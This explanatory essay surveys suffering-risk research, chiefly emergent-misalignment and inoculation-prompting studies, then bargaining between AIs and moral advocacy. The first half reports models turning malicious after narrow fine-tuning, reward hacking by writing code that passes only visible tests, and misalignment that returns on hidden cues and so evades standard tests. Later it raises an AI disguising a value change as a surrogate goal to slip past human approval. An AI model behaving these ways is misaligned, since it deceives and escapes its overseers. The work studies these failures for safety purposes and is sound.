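*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control groups that help to explain the effect. The original team trained one set of models on secure code, and another on the same insecure code but with users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause the effect. Betley's team suggested that the model became malicious when the best explanation for the code it was trained on was that the assistant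 meant harm.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, provides more direct evidence for this. The researchers trained GPT-4o to give bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They also produced the effect in a reasoning model by rewarding incorrect answers during reinforcement learning.

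Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. Stopping early avoided it while preserving an average of 93 per cent of what the models had learned, which is encouraging for developers who test for misalignment as they train. But larger models were more susceptible, and models that started out better aligned deteriorated more.

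### Inoculation prompting

In *inoculation prompting*, trainers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to show it unasked. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues developed the technique at CLR and demonstrated it on GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). As a harmless example, they rewrote the answers to some mathematics problems in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. But if every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the trainers remove that instruction after training, the model answers in English and still often uses capitals.

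To prevent emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example of insecure code. The model then has less to learn from the example, because the instruction already calls for malicious behaviour. They think this reduces the pressure to change how the model behaves in general. The models still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave malicious answers to other questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misaligned answers from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, fell from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

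Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in *Inoculation Prompting* and tested it in four other settings. One was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the visible test but fails on everything else. Asking for such code during training made the model less likely to write it later. Wording mattered a great deal. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

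Anthropic has also used inoculation prompting in training its own models, and Dubiński and colleagues say the company found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. So at least one idea from the small s-risk field has proved useful to a leading AI company. But because Wichers's team published at almost the same time, companies would probably have had the technique within months even if CLR hadn't worked on it. It is therefore fair to credit CLR with the months it saved and the attention it drew to the problem, but not with the whole benefit of the technique.

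Gloor's caveat about speeding up AI also applies to inoculation, which could help companies train capable models faster by making cheap, imperfect data safer to use. It lets developers keep the skills a model learns from flawed training data, with fewer of the bad behaviours. In one of Wichers's experiments, some models trained only on reward hacks wrote correct programs more often than they had before training.

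### What inoculation leaves behind

Later results suggest that inoculation works less well than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and then tested it with other instructions. The model behaved well under ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers when they told it to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. They call this pattern *conditional misalignment*, meaning that the misaligned behaviour returns when something in the conversation resembles the training.

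Their oddest example uses 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained on these answers called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked for their name in a particular format. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually reduced that rate to almost zero. But repeating the instruction after training raised it to nearly 100 per cent, and even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character often made the models call themselves Hitler again. The overall rate of misaligned answers rose much less, from 6 per cent without an instruction to 13 per cent with the original one.

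Other remedies have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model with this misalignment on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but it still gave misaligned answers when asked to format its replies as code, though only 0.41 per cent of the time. A developer who ran only the standard tests would conclude that the problem had gone.

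Two of CLR's own researchers, Riché and Warncke (2026), raised a different doubt in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They point out that any fixed sentence in the training data can become a cue, so the model may learn to behave badly only when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence then makes the model look better, whatever the sentence was about. In several of their seven experimental setups, irrelevant statements, such as one about the rotation of Venus, also suppressed some of the traits the models were learning. In models trained on insecure code, one irrelevant instruction significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways eliminated its benefit.

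Riché and Warncke think part of the effect may come from this simpler cause, though they can't say how large that part is. They don't think the earlier results were wrong about the direction of the effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports the view that a real effect remains. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt cut misaligned answers from about 7 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less, and prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts.

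Two papers from September 2026 show that the effect of inoculation may depend heavily on how it is done. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms that models inoculated against reward hacking score about as well on alignment tests as models that never learned to hack. It also reports training a model on documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, to get the same protection. The model expressed that belief, even when challenged in a debate, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a version that uses an invented word in the training instructions. Telling the finished model that it was in "quarantine mode", a phrase similar to those instructions, raised its misalignment on unfamiliar questions from 0.17 to 0.37.

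CLR has since developed a possible successor to inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a small removable add-on to have the bad trait, attach it while the main model learns its task, then discard it. On average, this suppressed bad traits better than inoculation prompting and left fewer hidden triggers. But results varied widely between experiments, the model also lost some good traits, and nobody has studied the method's effect on reinforcement learning.

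Yudkowsky's principle also raises a worry about all this work. Trainers who use an adapter against malice have to build a malicious component and attach it to a capable model, and one mistake could leave it there. That mistake would be embarrassing at worst with today's models, but with a much more powerful system it would be the kind of short step to disaster that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

### From bad answers to astronomical suffering

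These experiments measure what today's models write in short conversations. For the research to reduce s-risks, several things would have to be true that nobody has shown. Future systems would have to be similar enough to today's for the lessons to carry over. A malicious character would have to last through further training and guide what the system does over long periods, and the system would have to gain enough power to act on it.

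The first step has some support. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and larger models seem more prone to it. However, CLR concedes in its agenda that its picture of the assistant as a recombination of existing characters probably fits reinforcement learning less well. If companies train future systems mostly by rewarding success at long tasks, those systems' motives may have little to do with characters from human writing.

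The second step is much weaker. A model that suggests robbing a bank in one answer and gives sensible advice in the next doesn't clearly have a goal. Many answers that count as misaligned are crude, careless or criminal without being sadistic. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, a model completed a sentence about being betrayed by describing how it would make the traitor beg for their life before shooting them. That is closer to what CLR fears, but one vengeful sentence is little evidence of a lasting desire to cause suffering.

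Center on Long-Term Risk researchers acknowledge that they have no access to the systems they worry about and that no single path to catastrophe stands out, which makes it hard to reason backwards from preventing s-risks. They therefore look for insights that would be useful in many scenarios. This is a sensible way to choose research, but it makes the benefit very hard to measure. A 90 per cent reduction in malicious answers from GPT-4.1 doesn't imply that the risk from sadistic superintelligence falls by 90 per cent, or even by 1 per cent.

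Companies also have strong commercial reasons to remove malice that customers can see. Suffering reducers can add more by working on malice that ordinary tests miss, including the kind that returns only on a cue, and on traits such as spite that might show only once a system has power over others. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says it began studying in 2025 whether training an AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful.

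In mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk decided to narrow its empirical work to malevolent personas, and said it would publish an updated agenda soon. Its recent papers dealt with controlling which traits a model generalises, whether or not those traits were cruel. The Center gave no reason for the change in its update, but narrowing makes sense for a small group because few other researchers have a particular motive to distinguish a cruel AI from an indifferent one, while many have reason to stop models from cheating on tests.

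### Who should do the work

Alignment researchers at large companies and institutes might be better placed to do this work than s-risk specialists. People mostly came to s-risks because the worst futures alarmed them, not because they knew how to train neural networks. The most promising safeguards now depend on that knowledge and on access to powerful models. Wang and colleagues could study the internals of GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI.

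The work doesn't require suffering-focused values either. Mia Taylor, who does not hold a suffering-focused view, led CLR's research during the first part of 2025 and helped develop the personas agenda. She left that August, largely because of ethical differences with CLR. Daniel Tan, first author of CLR's inoculation paper, has worked with another organisation's alignment team since May 2026.

Even if alignment researchers are better than s-risk specialists at studying malice, they have a comparative advantage only if they give up less than others would by doing it. If they are ten times as productive as the specialists both at this and at everything else they might do, there is no special reason to move them. The strongest case is for people whose alignment research already touches on malice, since they can add a test for cruelty or compare a method's worst failures with little extra work.

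Relying only on ordinary alignment research would be risky, because it could make a near miss more likely while making uncontrolled AI less likely. Gloor admitted in 2016 that his institute had spent too long asking whether AI safety as a whole was good for suffering reducers. He came to think it was more useful to identify the parts of the field that clearly help. Specialists can do that without large computers, and can then persuade better-equipped researchers to run the experiments. CLR already works partly this way. In the first half of 2026, its researchers led three projects with 15 trainees in an outside mentoring programme, probably more people than it could have hired.

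## Research on preventing conflict between AIs

The seventh premise is that researchers can reduce the chance that conflict between advanced AIs leads to suffering on a vast scale. A war between such systems might harm enormous numbers of beings as a side effect, but threats could be worse. For example, an AI might threaten to create a million tormented minds unless a compassionate rival gave up some resource. It would gain nothing from the torment itself. It would choose this threat only because the rival cares about suffering, and the more the rival cares, the more effective the threat would be.

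Ordinary alignment research doesn't remove this danger, because two AIs that each do exactly what their owners want may still fight if the owners want incompatible things. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) argues in its beginner's guide that solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. Even an AI without the malice of the personas CLR studies may carry out a threat to make its next one believable.

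### Why capable agents fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 points by fighting, whoever won. Each can expect 50 - 20 = 30 points from war, so any split that gives both sides more than 30 is better for both. Jesse Clifton, who later ran the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), wrote a 2020 research agenda on the failure of such settlements, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. CLR still calls it influential on its *Research* page. Clifton drew on political scientists' explanations of why rational states go to war, and two of these are especially relevant to AI.

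One cause of conflict is private information. Suppose the first AI may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. With the weapon, it expects 60 points from a war and will refuse anything less. Its rival can't find out by asking, because an AI without the weapon would also claim to have it. The rival could offer 60 and keep 40 for certain. Or it could offer just over 30. It would then keep almost 70 if there is no weapon, but if there is one, the offer would lead to a war worth nothing to it. The low offer is better on average whenever the rival puts the chance of a weapon below about 43 per cent. If the chance is 25 per cent, a rational rival will make the low offer, and one time in four the result will be war.

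The other is the inability to make binding promises. Suppose the first AI is growing, and by next year will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. It will then expect 70 points from a war, so its rival can keep at most 30, and probably less. The rival may therefore prefer to fight now. The growing AI would promise not to exploit its future strength, but the rival has little reason to trust that promise if nothing will enforce it.

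Advanced AIs might overcome both problems by inspecting each other's code, or by building successors that must follow instructions others can check. But the ability to make binding commitments is also dangerous. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, Anthony DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in their demands before either finds out, and the demands would total 120 per cent. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands clashed. But an AI might expect its rival to exploit that promise by demanding more, and so decide to stand firm.

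Greater transparency may help or hurt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, though it would also let AIs verify cooperative ones.

Parties could avoid conflict by agreeing on a fair split in advance, but they may disagree about what is fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see tossing a coin to decide who swerves as an improvement. Each also has a reason to say they expect the other to swerve, whether or not they do.

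### Surrogate goals

Researchers have looked for ways to make conflict between AIs less harmful without first settling who should get what. One is to give an AI a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what it originally cares about. Suppose a compassionate AI has a rival that might threaten to torture simulated people. Before any bargaining starts, the compassionate AI's designers give it the extra goal of preventing the existence of platinum spheres of one exact, arbitrary diameter, and make it dislike the spheres slightly more than the torture. The rival can then threaten to make spheres instead. If the compassionate AI refuses to give in and the rival carries out its threat, the rival makes spheres and tortures nobody. Spheres are the usual example because nobody would otherwise want to make them and making them causes no suffering.

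For this to work, the rival has to prefer the new threat, and the compassionate AI has to respond to it just as it would have responded to the old one. Suppose the rival would lose 10 points by carrying out the torture and 9 by making the spheres, and the compassionate AI gives in to either threat 70 per cent of the time. The rival carries out its threat the other 30 per cent of the time, so it expects to lose 3 points if it threatens torture and 2.7 if it threatens spheres. It therefore chooses spheres, and still gets what it wants as often as before. If the compassionate AI gave in much less often to threats about spheres, the rival would go back to threatening torture. If the compassionate AI gave in more often, the rival would have a reason to make more threats.

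The rival must also believe that the new goal is real. DiGiovanni suggests that if the rival has doubts, the target could make it worthwhile for the rival to switch to the harmless threat by responding to that threat even when it is much easier to carry out than the original one.

The spheres resemble the meaningless number that Yudkowsky considered as a protection against sign errors. He expected an AI to leave such a goal out of its successors. An AI with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it, because the goal draws threats away from what the AI originally cared about. But a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion. The compassionate AI still loses whatever it concedes, and the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise have suffered when it refused.

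### The demand game

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI). A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An SPI is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict what the agents would have done without it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and an almost empty desert between them where geologists have found oil. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each pair below.

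| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands, with army | Bobbesia refrains, with army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, with army | -3, -3 | 2, 0 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
| Refrain, with army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
| Demand, no army | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Aliceland and Bobbesia are each better off with an army, whatever the other does, so both will arm. This leaves only the four outcomes in the top left of the table. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war and get -3 each.

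Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Neither parliament knows what the commissions will do, but the parliaments can give both commissions two new instructions. The commissions must not raise an army, and if both demand the desert, they must treat the outcome as if it were worth -3 to each country. In reality, if two unarmed leaders claim the same desert, the outcome is harmless and worth 1 to each country.

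The commissions' choice has the same structure as before. A commission that would have sent an army to demand the desert now sends its leader instead, and one that would have refrained still refrains.

| What the commissions would have done | Payoffs under the old instructions | Real payoffs under the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | -3, -3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
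| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, and each gains 4 points if there would have been a war. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war comes one time in sixteen. If the commissions would have played that way, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know any of these probabilities to see that the new instructions can't leave them worse off.

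The guarantee depends on the instruction to treat a harmless clash as a disaster. If the parliaments only banned armies, each commission would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did, so both would always demand it and each country would get 1. A parliament that expected to win the desert unopposed, and so get 2, would refuse that deal. If the commissions still treat a clash as if it were a war, each side keeps its bargaining power.

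### What the guarantee assumes

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. This assumption may fail if the commissions can make further binding commitments of their own, or if they play the same game repeatedly. The second is that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way. People often don't, because they pay attention to names and context as well as payoffs. A human commission might find it hard to dread a meeting of unarmed leaders as much as a war. This might be easier for software, though nobody can be sure that an AI trained on human writing would ignore names and context.

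Each parliament's instructions must also be visible and binding, and must apply only if the other parliament gives matching instructions. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed Aliceland and get 5 while Aliceland got -5. A parliament can protect itself with the instruction "if their instructions match ours, play the new game, and otherwise send the army". *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores SPIs based on commitments that the parties can verify only afterwards, which might be easier to arrange.

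Finally, a harmless substitute for the war has to exist. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding out whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study more flexible commitments, which turn the result of a purely symbolic game between the delegates into real actions and payments between the players. In 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes, they found that payments made SPIs considerably more common and more valuable. Real conflicts are not random games, so the experiment is better evidence about which methods are more powerful than about how many wars they could prevent.

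They also propose selling the risk of conflict to an outsider. In their version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 points in a crash, and every other outcome is worth 6 points to the pair. The drivers agree to play a symbolic game and never really crash. If the symbolic game ends in a crash, they still get the 6 points but pay 24 to whoever holds a contract they sold beforehand, which leaves them as badly off as a real crash would. A buyer who expects one crash in 36 games should pay two-thirds of a point for the contract, and the drivers share that money whatever happens. If AIs could replace a conflict with a payment in this way, it would be a great improvement, but both would need something to pay with and somebody they trusted to buy the contract.

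### Why one side might still refuse

Agents may refuse to use an SPI even though everyone does at least as well under it as under the original strategies. DiGiovanni gives two main reasons. An agent may fear that others will bargain harder once they know it has agreed to soften the conflict. The parties may also want different SPIs. For example, if one SPI gave the desert to Aliceland whenever both leaders turned up, Aliceland would prefer it and Bobbesia would not, so they would have to bargain over which SPI to use.

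In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) present a method called *renegotiation*. Each agent submits a program that first bargains as it would have without renegotiation. If this results in a costly conflict and the other agent's program can also renegotiate, each program proposes a less harmful outcome. If the proposals match, both programs accept that outcome.

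In DiGiovanni's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands half, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if those demands conflict, they fight for control without the device. In a less destructive version, they simulate a war and honour the result. DiGiovanni cites single combat, in which two champions could settle a dispute without a battle that would kill many soldiers, as a historical precedent, but adds that such precedents differ from AI conflict in important ways.

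DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that under certain conditions each agent prefers to take part in a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), and that none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other side's demands. The conditions are demanding. The agents must commit independently, be able to check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and not expect anyone who refuses an SPI to bargain harder against those who accept. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the agents may not need to commit independently. He also says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so leaves an agent open to exploitation.

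Oesterheld has also pointed out that showing an SPI is better than the default doesn't show that it is better than every other option. A country might do better by publicly committing itself to invade. SPIs are therefore most convincing as a way to limit the damage between parties that already want to avoid a catastrophe, and less convincing as protection against a party that profits from moving first.

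### The programme in 2026

In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely. Outside participants stressed that the researchers needed to clarify more of the concepts and test AI models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR took this advice into account in its research agenda, which DiGiovanni wrote and CLR published in April. The agenda's three parts are evaluations, conceptual research and preparation for AI systems to do some of the work.

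The evaluations are meant to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out an SPI later, for instance when a user asks for an irrevocable ultimatum. They also check whether models misunderstand what an SPI is, are overconfident about disputed questions, or make commitments in high-stakes negotiations without using the time they have to look for alternatives. DiGiovanni plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. He also wants to see whether giving a model good material about SPIs is enough to improve its behaviour.

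By the summer CLR had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make such commitments. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how he would continue these tests and what he would count as a clear failure. The evidence so far is preliminary. In his experience, which he calls anecdotal, current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs even with plenty of context, though they help with some tasks. He thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much we can learn about later models from today's. If the tests prove uninformative, he intends to put more effort into the other two parts of the agenda.

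The conceptual research concerns what would make agents willing to use SPIs and how decisions made early on might make that impossible. For the third part, CLR is building a benchmark to find out which research tasks it can safely give to AI assistants.

CLR says its "very limited capacity" is holding back progress. Only one of the eight fellows in its 2026 summer programme worked on SPIs, compared with six on personas. It planned to run a four-week online course in August, partly to find people to hire.

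AI companies don't appear to have adopted any of the proposals. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to turn its drafts into concrete requests during 2026, and in April DiGiovanni still intended to write the pitch to companies. His planned requests are modest, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training data. CLR's summer update mentions no company that has agreed to one. Anthropic did adopt inoculation prompting, but that solved a problem the company already had.

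### Whether AIs would do it anyway

An AI clever enough to wage a catastrophic war might also see that both sides could avoid the worst of it. DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but he thinks the remaining chance of failure is worth working on because the stakes are so large.

The more likely AIs are to use SPIs anyway, the less the programme can achieve. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AIs will use SPIs whatever anyone does now, and the research raises it to 92 per cent. In expectation, the research then prevents 2 per cent of the suffering that SPIs could prevent. That may still be a great deal of suffering, and it is a fifth of the preventable suffering that would otherwise have remained. If the chance was already 99 per cent, the research could prevent at most 1 per cent.

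The case for acting early is that people or AIs might rule out SPIs by mistake. DiGiovanni imagines developers who, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. A safety team might reasonably disagree, since an AI that wanted different values would have a reason to describe the change as a surrogate goal. The scenario is also quite specific, and more ordinary mistakes, such as a hasty ultimatum, seem a better reason for the research.

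### How the work could backfire

If agents expect an SPI to make conflict less harmful, they may demand more. Suppose two AIs make incompatible demands 10 per cent of the time without an SPI, and 20 per cent of the time when they expect one to protect them. If the SPI works in 80 per cent of those clashes, real conflict falls from 10 per cent to 4. If it works in only 30 per cent, real conflict rises to 14. In this example, promoting SPIs does harm if they work less than half the time.

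DiGiovanni discusses two rules that might prevent this. The first requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. The second, stricter rule requires it to make the demands it would have made had it known from the start that the other side would refuse. An AI that demands 60 per cent from everyone obeys the first rule, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that the other side would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the second rule is necessary. If it is, the order in which an AI adopts a surrogate goal and sets its demands may matter a great deal. If it adopts the goal first, it will set its demands knowing that it really has something to lose. If it sets its demands first, expecting the goal to protect it, it may ask for too much.

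Teaching a model about SPIs could also have less predictable side effects, such as changing how aggressively it bargains in general. DiGiovanni therefore wants to correct only narrow, obvious mistakes and leave the model's broader bargaining style alone. He also plans to keep CLR's benchmark private by default, because companies could use it to improve their models' general reasoning.

The same worry applies to much other work on s-risks. For example, making AIs care more about suffering could give extortionists more to threaten them with. CLR tends to favour targeted projects because they have fewer unintended effects. It has also been trying to identify real-world developments that would show when its proposals are safe to implement.

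Some researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have taken the worry about unforeseen effects further. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé develop ways to set aside consequences that one has no idea how to judge. They conclude that doing so favours helping people and animals in the near term over trying to improve the distant future. Their argument would count against SPI research unless its effects are unusually predictable, and equally against campaigning for a permanent ban to prevent suffering in the distant future.

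### If AI is delayed or never built

Most of this research is useful only if several powerful AIs exist. A single dominant AI would have nobody on Earth to bargain with. Vinding thinks such dominance is extremely unlikely, and anyone who agrees should put more value on preventing conflict. If a permanent ban succeeded, the research would lose nearly all its value. It might still help in human disputes, since Oesterheld and Conitzer's delegates could be people working under contract, but that is not why suffering reducers fund it.

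A pause would affect the three parts of the programme differently. The mathematics would remain useful, and the few people who work on it would have more time to find out when agents would agree to an SPI. If the pause also let more developers catch up, there would be more potential conflicts to prevent. The tests of present models would remain partly useful, unless developers eventually resumed with very different systems. The plan to hand research over to AI assistants would suffer most, because it depends on those assistants improving. CLR has so few researchers that it would have to hope extra years of human work made up for the help it had expected from AI.

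## Moral advocacy and suffering-focused AI governance

Research on safeguards and bargaining could succeed completely and still leave advanced AI controlled by people who don't mind if animals or digital minds suffer. Moral advocates try to change what those people want, the subject of the eighth premise. Many of them describe their aim as widening the *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests a community takes into account. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) argue that altruists should prioritise this strategy to prevent suffering risks. Their ethical case requires only that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent and that humans now ignore the interests of many of them.

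### How values could reach an AI

Concern for suffering could influence AI in several ways. Developers choose which behaviour to reward in training, so their values may affect the goals a system learns. Voters can press governments for laws on how companies build and use AI. Advocates may also persuade a few people to become safety researchers or regulators, who then do useful work the advocates hadn't planned.

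Working through developers may not help if alignment research fails, because human values may then have no effect on an AI's goals, as Gloor mentions near the end of his essay on AI as a lever. A compassionate developer who can't give an AI the intended goals will build the same indifferent AI as anyone else. Suppose advocacy would prevent 10 per cent of the suffering from an AI that its developers control and none from an uncontrolled one, and that both would otherwise cause the same amount. Advocacy then prevents 5 per cent of the expected suffering if the chance of control is one in two, and 2 per cent if it is one in five. Gloor therefore suggests that advocates may achieve most among the groups likely to control an AI's goals.

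The caveat matters less for laws that apply before deployment. A ban on a painful training method would protect AI systems during training whether or not the finished product had the intended goals. But no law would restrain an AI that had already escaped control.

If developers do succeed in controlling an AI's goals, their values matter a great deal. Leighton and Veldran warn that aligning powerful AI with our "current, flawed societal values" could preserve today's moral blind spots and even lock them in. Advocates and alignment researchers therefore depend on each other. Tomasik puts the chance that human control would mean less suffering at 52 per cent. That chance would rise if advocates made the people in control reliably more compassionate, and a pause that helped humans keep control would then be worth more to a suffering reducer.

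### Baumann's overview of priorities

The fullest short list of what suffering reducers could do comes from Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*. It has five parts:

- improving values, by widening the moral circle and developing suffering-focused ethics
- improving politics and governance
- research on bargaining and escalating conflicts
- worst-case AI safety
- capacity building, which means preparing a community of compassionate people to act well later

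Baumann puts values first because he considers the values of future decision-makers "arguably the most fundamental determinant" of how the future goes. He says that whether advocacy is the best option depends on how easily anyone can change society, whether some group will lock in its values, and whether advocates need to act now or can leave the work to better-informed successors. He also sees a strong case for making capacity building a main priority, and warns against focusing only on persuading as many people as possible.

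Some of Baumann's political proposals would do more to change who governs AI than to change public beliefs. He and David Althaus have looked for ways to reduce the influence of malevolent people, whom they identify by four traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism. Few people want a sadistic ruler, so this effort should win support much more easily than concern for insects or software. It also directly addresses one of the worst possibilities, a cruel dictator with an obedient superintelligence.

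Baumann left out measures he thought likely to backfire by causing controversy, such as "trying to stop technological progress altogether". He mentioned this example briefly in brackets, without arguing that it would backfire. A ban on superintelligence would also be far narrower than an end to technological progress, and he was writing four years before the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures from across the political spectrum. His omission is therefore weak evidence that such a ban would be a mistake.

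### How much concern is enough

The debate about advocacy in effective altruism began in April 2013, when Tomasik argued that spreading values is often more important than reducing the risk of extinction (EA Forum's *Moral advocacy* page lists the main contributions). A small movement can grow by several per cent with modest effort, whereas even a large organisation would struggle to change the probability of extinction by a tenth of a per cent. If only a movement's supporters would create what they value, 5 per cent more supporters might mean 5 per cent more of it in the future.

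A suffering reducer has to change that argument before using it, because suffering can occur whoever is in charge. Suppose 5,000 of the 500 million people who will shape the future give priority to suffering, and a campaign adds 50 more. The movement has grown by 1 per cent, but if everyone has equal influence, and suffering falls in proportion to the influence of those who give it priority, the campaign has prevented only one ten-millionth of the suffering.

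Advocacy looks better if the first people to care achieve the most. Baumann makes this case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, which he first published on his own website in 2017. A minority can start with the easiest remedies. He says simple welfare rules and stunning before slaughter already prevent much of the suffering farmed animals would otherwise endure, although most people care fairly little about these animals. If the fraction of suffering prevented were the square root of the share of influence held by people who care, a movement with 1 per cent of the influence would prevent 10 per cent of the suffering, and one with 25 per cent would prevent half. The 50 recruits would achieve about 160 times as much as in the proportional case.

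Nobody knows the shape of this curve, and farming is hard to reconcile with an optimistic one. Anthis and Paez report that about 87 per cent of American adults believe farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet around 99 per cent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. The share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5 or 6 per cent since 1999. Baumann concedes that factory farming remains horrific, and says a little concern achieves a lot only if people apply it consistently to all sentient beings.

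Advocates must therefore choose between changing attitudes and changing behaviour. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* very tentatively favours attitudes because the potential gain is larger, but finds that promoting behaviours may be slightly less likely to backfire. The American figures are a reason to put some effort into laws and products, since most people already hold the relevant belief and it has had little effect.

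### A contest between values

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Tomasik two months later in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He doubts that altruists can change long-term social values, but his main objection is that success "would not be particularly desirable". If one group spends 100 hours pulling society towards its values and a rival spends 100 hours pulling it back, they have wasted 200 hours that could have gone to something both wanted, such as preventing a war.

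A later LessWrong post, *Considerations for growing the pie*, quotes Christiano on this reasoning. He argues that everyone can use their resources either to enlarge the pie or to take a bigger slice, and that everyone would prefer a world where people enlarged it. He thinks this gives each person a reason to cooperate, even if they can't realistically hope that others will do the same. He adds that altruists achieve much of what they do because the rest of the world basically supports them. The post also warns that you and your friends may be wrong about what is good. One commenter objected that the biggest winners seem to be people who grab as much pie as they can while telling everyone else to make it grow.

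Tomasik at first resisted Christiano's argument but later came to find the case for compromise more persuasive, though he didn't give up on advocacy. In his essay on compromise, he distinguishes between kinds of persuasion. A campaigner against the death penalty who offers evidence, logic and clear thought experiments benefits open-minded listeners, who end up better informed by their own standards. A campaigner who relies on deceptive images, ominous music and smears only takes power from the other side.

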